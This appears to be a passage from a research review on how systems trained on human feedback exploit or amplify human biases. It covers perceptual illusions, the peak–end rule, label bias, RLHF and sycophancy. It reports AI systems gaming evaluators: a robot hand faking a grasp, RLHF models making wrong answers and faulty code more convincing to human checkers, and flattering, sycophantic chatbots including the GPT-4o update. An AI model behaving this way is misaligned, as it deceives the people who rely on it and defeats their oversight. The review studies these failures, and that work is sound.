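Robust networks also remain poor models of people in some respects. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two robust networks would confidently label differently. They produced 1,008 such images from four networks and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for each image they saw. The networks matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people who judged an image agreed, the networks did no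 better than chance.

The design partly explains this result. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person's choice, and the four rates had to average 50%. One network could still have matched people far more often than the others, but all four rates were close to 50%. The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks not used in the search. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted small changes were no closer to human judgment than the rest.

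Searching with a single robust network would therefore find some images that mislead people and others that mislead only the network. For a value learner, the second kind of failure would be an output that scores highly under its model but that people dislike. People would probably notice and complain. The first kind, an illusion, is harder to catch because the people who could complain are satisfied with the output.

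### Learning one person's perception

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the vision experiment closest to a value learner, because its networks learned from human judgments before the search began. The researchers first generated handwritten digits that networks could not classify clearly, for example by pushing one network towards "3" and another towards "7". They collected usable answers from 246 people on 19,943 of these images. Training a network on the answers improved its accuracy in predicting them by about 20%. Further training on one person's answers added about 5%, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people.

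The researchers then invited 18 people to a laboratory and trained a personal network on each person's answers to about 500 images. For each of 18 pairings, they generated about 180 new digits meant to look like one number to one person and a different number to the other. The two people split between the intended numbers only about 3 percentage points more often than for the earlier images. But when they split, each saw the number meant for them about 12 points more often.

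This is a modest degree of control, and an ambiguous digit has no correct reading, so changing how someone reads it does not make them wrong. But it took only a few hundred answers per person. A chatbot or recommender could collect that many judgments from a regular user, although using them to learn someone's taste or political views may be much harder than learning how they read a digit.

### Choosing more pain

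People in the vision experiments had nothing to lose by misjudging an image, but *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that an error of memory can lead people to choose something that hurts. In the short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most still found the extra 30 seconds painful, but distinctly less so. When the researchers later asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one.

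The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argued that adding moments of misery to an experience should always make it worse, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. By that standard the majority chose wrongly, though some philosophers think remembered experience should count too.

The usual explanation is the peak–end rule, under which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense and final moments and give little weight to its duration. *From Experience to Memory* traces the rule to an experiment in which people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short, plotless film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of the most extreme slider position and the final one predicted these overall ratings best.

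Suppose a learner has to choose a cold-water trial and has only people's remembered ratings to go on. For illustration, let discomfort be 8 out of 10 at 14 °C and fall by 2 for each degree that the water warms, and let

remembered discomfort = (peak + end) / 2.

The table compares the two real trials with an imaginary one in which the water keeps warming at the same rate, 1 °C every 30 seconds, until it no longer hurts. Total discomfort is the sum of the scores for every second.

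| Trial | Time in water | Total discomfort | Average discomfort | Remembered discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 °C throughout | 60 s | 480 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 °C for 60 s, then warming to 15 °C | 90 s | 690 | 7.7 | 7 |
| 14 °C for 60 s, then warming to 18 °C | 180 s | 960 | 5.3 | 4 |

The learner would choose the last trial, which involves twice as much discomfort as the first but is remembered as half as bad. It would have no reason to warm the water faster, because under this rule the time spent in pain doesn't affect the rating. It adds pain only because something else has already determined how bad the worst moment will be. It would skip the cold water altogether if it could, since the remembered discomfort would then be zero.

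*More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) considers doctors who can unnecessarily prolong a patient's pain during a medical procedure but make it milder at the end, so that the patient judges the whole episode less bad. Ethicists still debate the practice, as in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*. A system trained to schedule procedures by patients' later ratings would adopt it unless its designers had ruled it out.

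Collecting choices instead of ratings would not help. When 69% of people choose the long trial, a model that initially recommended both trials equally often would recommend the long one 98% of the time at η = 5.

Asking people how they feel from moment to moment would give the learner different information from asking them to remember how they felt. People's momentary and remembered judgments of their well-being typically correlate at between 0.40 and 0.80 (Scharbert, 2025). Part of the difference is noise from random forgetting and imperfect questionnaires, but the peak–end rule also adds bias.

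A learner could also improve remembered ratings by changing the memory without changing the experience. *Misremembering pain* (2019) cites research in which people often failed to notice false information about their own past decisions and preferences. A chatbot that gave a user a flattering summary of their week might get better ratings for the week.

### Disputes about the peak–end rule

The peak-end rule has held up well overall. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the published studies and found a large effect of peaks and ends that held across the conditions they examined. The effect was stronger than that of an experience's length or beginning, but only about as strong as that of its overall average, so people may be remembering something close to an average.

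A learner that went by average pain would also pick the 180-second trial, because adding a milder stretch to a painful experience lowers the average, as the table shows. The main difference is that this learner could put the milder stretch anywhere, while one that followed the peak–end rule would save it for the end. The extra pain comes from neglecting duration, which both learners do.

Duration neglect is hard to isolate because longer tasks usually differ in other ways too. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes people who used an app to learn either a short or a long list of words. Those with the long list spent much more time but remembered the task as no less pleasant. Peaks and ends accounted for 57.9% of the variation in remembered feeling and predicted it better than the average did. But the long list also demanded more effort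 and may have given a greater sense of achievement. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of duration. Participants reconstructed their feelings about each page afterwards, so the study compared two kinds of memory.

The peak-end rule may not extend to simple pleasures. A 2008 experiment found that people were less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three attempts to repeat this result, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, none of which found the effect. A learner trained on these people's ratings would not have been rewarded for withholding the second gift.

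## Experiments that train AI on biased human judgments

Most of the networks in the vision experiments learned from photographs, and the researchers told their programs to look for misleading images. A more direct test is to train an AI on judgments with a known bias and measure the bias in what it learns. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this with a bias of only 3 percentage points, then had new people work with the trained network. Other researchers have trained AI systems to win people's approval and checked whether the behaviour people approved of was good.

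### A small bias in judging faces

In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the person then said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that changed gradually from a sad expression to a happy one, so every array had a true average. The researchers made exactly half of the arrays more sad.

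People called 53% of the arrays "more sad". The figure was 57% in the first quarter of the trials and 52% after that, so practice removed much of the bias. The researchers then trained a convolutional network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. It labelled 65% of the 300 "more sad".

The same kind of network had almost no bias when it learned from the true labels. People were right about only 63% of the arrays, and Glickman and Sharot suspected that this noise had enlarged the bias. To test this, they trained the network on two more sets of labels, both tilted 3 points towards "more sad". One set was otherwise accurate and the other was otherwise random.

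| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random labels with a tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network copied the bias when the labels were mostly accurate. When they were random, it called every array "more sad".

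### Why noise enlarges a bias

A classifier has to give each array one label. Let q be the probability that an array with certain features carries the label "more sad" in the training data. The classifier will match the most labels if it follows the rule

choose "more sad" whenever q > 0.5.

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so q is 0.53 for every array and the rule always gives "more sad", which matches 53% of the labels. Training for accuracy favours this extreme answer over reproducing the proportions in the data, because a classifier that chose "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2% of the labels.

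Switching 3% of the accurate labels mislabels about 6% of the happy arrays. If the researchers picked those arrays at random, q is 0.06 for a happy array, and the rule gives the right answer every time, so an ideal classifier would have removed all of the bias. The real network kept 3 points of it, perhaps because it could not always separate borderline happy arrays from the rest.

People's answers fall between these cases. Suppose that the sadness of the arrays follows a bell curve, and that people add a constant bias and a random error to it before they answer. They would be right 63% of the time and choose "more sad" 53% of the time if the random error had a standard deviation about 2.3 times that of sadness, and the bias were about 0.19 standard deviations of sadness. A classifier that measured sadness perfectly and always chose the answer people were more likely to give would remove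 their random error but keep their bias, so it would choose "more sad" for 58% of arrays.

That accounts for less than half of the increase. The rest could come from the network's own inaccuracy, because a network that can't tell arrays apart defaults to the more common label. If its measure of sadness had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the same rule would make it choose "more sad" 65% of the time and be right 65% of the time. The real network chose "more sad" 65% of the time and was right 66% of the time.

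The network was also slightly more accurate than the people who trained it, despite having five times their bias. An engineer who compared only accuracy would have replaced the people with the network.

A reward model trained on the same answers would not necessarily amplify the bias, because it can represent a 53 to 47 split as a small difference in scores. The bias grows when a system has to choose one answer, as a classifier always does and a chatbot nearly does after training at high η.

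### People who work with the biased network

Fifty new people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

People's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, are more revealing. They called 51% of the arrays "more sad" in the first 50 trials and 61% in the last 50. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new arrays.

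The researchers also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied 100 arrays with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They called 55% of these "more sad", which was not clearly different from the 53% in the first group. Another 50 people then saw this group's answers while they judged arrays. Their own first answers averaged 51% "more sad" and showed no clear drift.

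People had less bias to pass on than the network did, but beliefs about the source also mattered. In two further groups, the researchers misinformed participants about whose answers they were seeing:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 51% | 61% |
| Network | Person | 51% | 55% |
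| People | Network | 49% | 55% |

The human answers in the last row had no clear effect on people who knew the answers came from other people. The human chain therefore stayed stable partly because people had little trust in one another. Glickman and Sharot point out that it may be rational to learn from a system that seems better at the task, and the network was slightly more accurate than the first group.

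The researchers call the process a feedback loop, but they ran it only once and did not train a second network on the answers of the people who had reached 61%. Under the majority rule, such a network might lean even further towards "more sad". But people who only learn from a network have no obvious reason to become more biased than it is, and people who practised alone became less biased.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Scientific American has reported on other research in which people continued to show an AI's bias after they stopped using it.

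### Dots, pictures and apologies

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot scripted the AI's answers instead of training it on human judgments, so the experiment tests only the effect on people. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second, then estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They worked in turn with three programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size.

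People again answered before they saw the program's answer. Their estimates were on average 0.6 points too high when they worked alone, 2.7 points too high with the biased program, and 1.2 points too high with the noisy program. The result with the noisy program was not clearly different from working alone. People had adopted some of the biased program's error, but they could not adopt a bias from the noisy program because its errors were random. In a group of 50 who worked only with the biased program, the bias averaged 5 points and grew over time.

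The accurate program instead reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and a group that worked with it for longer improved by 3.6 points. So people learn from a machine's answers whether they are good or bad, and are poor at telling which they are getting. Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their judgments by the same relative amount.

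The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six faces, differing in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and chose again. They picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Because the task had no correct answer, the experiment is better evidence that the pictures influenced people's choices than that they made those choices less accurate.

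Later work has found mixed effects of AI on stereotypes. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, wrote that nobody had shown AI raising people's stereotyping above its existing level. They reported both increases and reversals. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* found that stereotyped AI pictures did not raise implicit gender bias, which researchers measure indirectly rather than by asking people, but that pictures that went against the stereotype lowered this bias. The stereotyped pictures may not have raised it because people have already seen so many that a few more make little difference.

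Conversations with AI can also change people's behaviour. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study of 2,405 people, published in *Science*. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve a conflict. Telling participants that the response came from an AI made no difference, whereas the label mattered a good deal in the face experiment.

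Most of these experiments paired one person with one machine. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites two recent studies of mixed groups of people and AIs, with more encouraging results. In one, AI-only groups lost variety as they revised stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance between variety and creativity. The other found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. A bias that spreads from one machine to one person may therefore not spread through a population in the same way.

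### The robot hand

The face network learned only to predict labels, and its training did not reward it for influencing what people saw. RLHF does reward a system for behaviour that looks good to people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Christiano wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes an early version. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The developers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for noise but not for an error that everyone makes.

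OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that benefited from its evaluators' perceptual error. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it held its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The evaluators saw a flat picture and could not judge depth.

The robot could learn to do this by trial and error, without a model of human vision. If it happened to put its hand in front of the object and people preferred those clips, training would make the movement more common. As with the finned lines, the search found a case that people misjudge, although the evaluators' depth perception was no worse than before.

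The engineers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They did not change the learning method. OpenAI reported the case as an example and did not say how often such tricks appeared, so it shows that a search can find a weak point in human judgment but not how likely this is.

The same project had a different kind of failure when the engineers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. A program that played the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted because its comparisons all came from early clips. New comparisons could correct this, since anyone who watched the endless rally could see the problem, but new comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the robot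 hand's behavior.

### Language models that convince their evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models and measured its size. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are far less capable than today's best models. In the question-answering task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

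For question answering, the researchers used two reward models. The task-specific reward was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general reward was trained on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

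Human evaluators then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct evaluations and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

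| Task and reward | Evaluations that were wrong, before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

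The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards, so they hadn't become lazier. But the model's arguments for wrong answers were now less often self-contradictory, and it made better use of invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The program the model had written before RLHF passed 58%, and evaluators could easily find its mistake.

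To check whether the imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models that earned a reward only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. In a human evaluation on 160 of the questions, these models were more accurate than before training, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This is strong evidence that the choice of reward mattered. The reason is less clear, because on the question task the correctness reward did not depend on the model's arguments, so it gave the model no incentive to make them convincing.

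The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and similar probes had identified that code almost perfectly. But this probe did little better than chance on the programs from ordinary RLHF.

### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), disputed this after examining the code. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models had not seen the passages at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training,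 the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages and a newer language model, prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the prompt, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text therefore explains much of the original model's failure to improve.

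*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. They also said that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software. The first point is reasonable, since the robot hand's evaluators also lacked information they needed. But the original paper did not mention the cuts, and hiding the passage from the model being trained removes its honest way of earning approval rather than imitating a weakness in the evaluators.

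Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, so they may explain less of that result. The original human data still show that training can make wrong outputs more convincing. It is now unclear how often this happens when a model can earn the same reward with correct ones.

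Both findings could hold. Suppose RLHF with full passages raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. People would then receive and accept a wrong answer 20% of the time (0.28 × 0.702), down from 24% before training (0.51 × 0.467). They would be misled less often, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

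*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Rewarding correct statements might reduce the unverified claims but would do little about paltering, because each statement is true.

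## Biases in annotators' ratings and in released models

Much of the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment concerns its setup. The ratings that developers routinely collect and the models they release show which biases arise outside an experiment. Annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the user, sound confident, run long or use familiar wording. It is harder to show that these tendencies caused the biases in released models.

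### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training the reward model for its chatbot Claude 2. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature:

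P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))).

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score split into parts a person can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so even an answer with the strongest feature would win only about 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness. The analysis controls for this using GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for correct answers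 that GPT-4 mislabelled.

A second test avoided this problem by using 266 misconceptions, so that the user was always wrong. It used Claude 2's reward model to compare persuasive answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but the comparison was uneven because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions.

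Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern, generally preferring the explained corrections but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and had not written the prompts. Using separate raters, which Shapira and colleagues expected to help, therefore doesn't remove the problem when the raters can't tell who is right.

The effect on the trained model was mixed. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to a user's suggested answer and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began.

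The researchers also had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception, though some of these were truthful. For the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of the cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

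All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are now several generations old.

### Confident answers and missed errors

A confident tone can stop raters from noticing mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the texts, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated the tone. The researchers themselves marked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

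Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This is closer to a visual illusion than most annotation biases are, because the workers were asked about facts and not about which tone they liked. However, the evidence depends on marking by the researchers, who knew what they were looking for.

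Raters also had trouble judging each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer the model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. Their low opinion of the answer seems to have led them to find other faults in it.

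Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Either correlation could arise because better answers deserve more confidence or more technical language. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, so a rater with little time might be wise to trust them.

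It is unclear whether annotators' preference for confidence made a trained model more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. But the two models came from different developers and differed greatly in size, and Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, using another method. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

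### Length, in writing and in speech

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, perhaps because they contain more information or look more thorough. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Samia Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

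Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people's preference for longer answers depends on whether they read or hear them. They took 100 prompts with two answers each. Some participants read the answers, and others heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each answer from 1 to 100.

Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers. This difference was only just statistically significant, but it makes sense because readers could skim, whereas listeners had to play each answer to the end before rating it.

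The two groups' average ratings also favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, little better than chance. Some of this disagreement was noise, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear wins. But the effect of listening also varied between prompts by more than noise would explain. Developers who turn written comparisons into speech to train a voice assistant may therefore be teaching it the wrong preferences.

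Broukhim and colleagues also measured how much raters agreed, on a scale where 1 means a new set of raters would reproduce the scores exactly. Among readers, reliability was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of nine. Averaging makes a dataset look more trustworthy whether or not the raters' shared preference for length is sensible, and it doesn't remove that preference. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so the study doesn't show how much of the preference a chatbot would learn.

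### Familiar wording

Annotators also seem to favour answers that sound like typical text, a tendency that Zhang and others (2025) called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises the finding as a preference for answers to which a pretrained language model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

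The exponential formula for training shows why a small bias of this kind could matter. Suppose that an answer's score is its merit plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = merit(y) + α ln π₀(y),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. After training,

π_η(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + ηα) × e^(η × merit(y)).

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model begins a story with one of two equally good lines, using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Annotators would prefer the first, more familiar line only 51% of the time, which nobody would notice in a few hundred comparisons. But the model would use that line 69% of the time at η = 10 and 92% of the time at η = 50. A reward model that fit the ratings perfectly would not prevent this, because the ratings include the bonus for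 familiarity.

There is some evidence of such a bonus in reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common tokens scored higher than they should have. But developers build reward models out of pretrained language models, so the bonus could have come from those models and not from annotators. The ten reward models also ranked tokens very differently although their developers had trained them for similar purposes, so no single one is a good guide to what annotators like.

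*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when a prompt called for an even spread of choices. The paper links this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

Skobelev and colleagues found, however, that fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real human responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers were more varied than those of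 human programmers. Fine-tuning moved both the high and the low ratios towards 1.

These models learned from samples of what people wrote, not from judgments about which answer was better. Training on many people's writing can reproduce its variety, whereas training on which of two answers most people prefer does not. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning does not by itself make models repetitive, and leaves typicality bias in ratings as a possible cause. In a study that Skobelev and colleagues cite, some families of models lost the most variety while learning from example answers, and others while learning from comparisons.

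### Who is rating, and in what state

An annotator may judge answers differently after a hard day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work under prolonged stress may come to reward different answers, possibly ones that immediately offer strong emotional validation. The effect is noise if bad days fall at random, but it becomes a bias if many annotators are under strain for months, even if they never influence one another.

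Suppose, for illustration, that rested annotators choose a warm answer over a measured one 50% of the time, strained annotators choose it 60% of the time, and each group supplies half of the ratings. Warm answers are then chosen 55% of the time in the dataset, and the reward model gives them the same 0.20 advantage that agreement had in the muscle example. Nobody could identify the cause from the data, since public datasets rarely record what annotators were doing before they rated the answers.

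This is only a hypothesis so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions and propose an audit that outsiders could run on public models, but they have not run it. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers.

Volunteers' ratings have different problems. On compar:IA, a website run by the French government, anyone can ask a question and vote between two models' answers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site names the models only after the vote, so brand loyalty can't affect it. But voters still see each answer's style, and differences in style are more noticeable side by side than in ordinary use. Users also decide for themselves whether to take part and what to ask,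 and almost a third of their questions concern science, technology or education. Termignon and colleagues therefore present their ranking of models as a record of users' preferences rather than of the models' performance.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began removing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

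OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

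A small change in the mix of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeable answer, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeable answer 2 points higher. If the ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main signal, the correction leads by 0.2. At 0.6 times the weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2. With η at 10, a model that started out undecided would agree with the user 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that looks harmless or even useful when engineers test it alone can change which answer the model favors when they combine it with other signals.

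OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, the update did well on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, but a trial that relies on users' approval is biased in the same way as a reward that relies on it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, which was in effect an imprecise check on that bias. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it.

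This is the clearest public case of a developer tracing a product's fault to user ratings. It is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Other released models flatter users too. The study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, whose participants became less willing to apologise after sycophantic advice, also compared 11 leading models with people. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The percentage is relative, so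 if people approved of an action 40% of the time, the models would approve of it about 60% of the time. Participants also preferred the sycophantic answers and trusted them more. A developer who trains on such users' ratings, or keeps whichever version they return to, therefore has a reason to make models more flattering.

### Models that are more biased than people

Some biases in released models are stronger than those of the people they learned from, and at least one has no human counterpart. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. People also tend to judge harm from action more severely than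 harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias.

A second experiment, with 474 people, found the same result and another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both when a user asks whether to report a colleague and when the user asks whether to keep quiet. The people in the study showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

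The omission bias is amplified in the sense that it is larger in the AI than in people. Whether it is a mistake depends on one's moral philosophy, since many people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes–no bias is a mistake under any moral view, because it is inconsistent to advise both against reporting a colleague and against keeping quiet.

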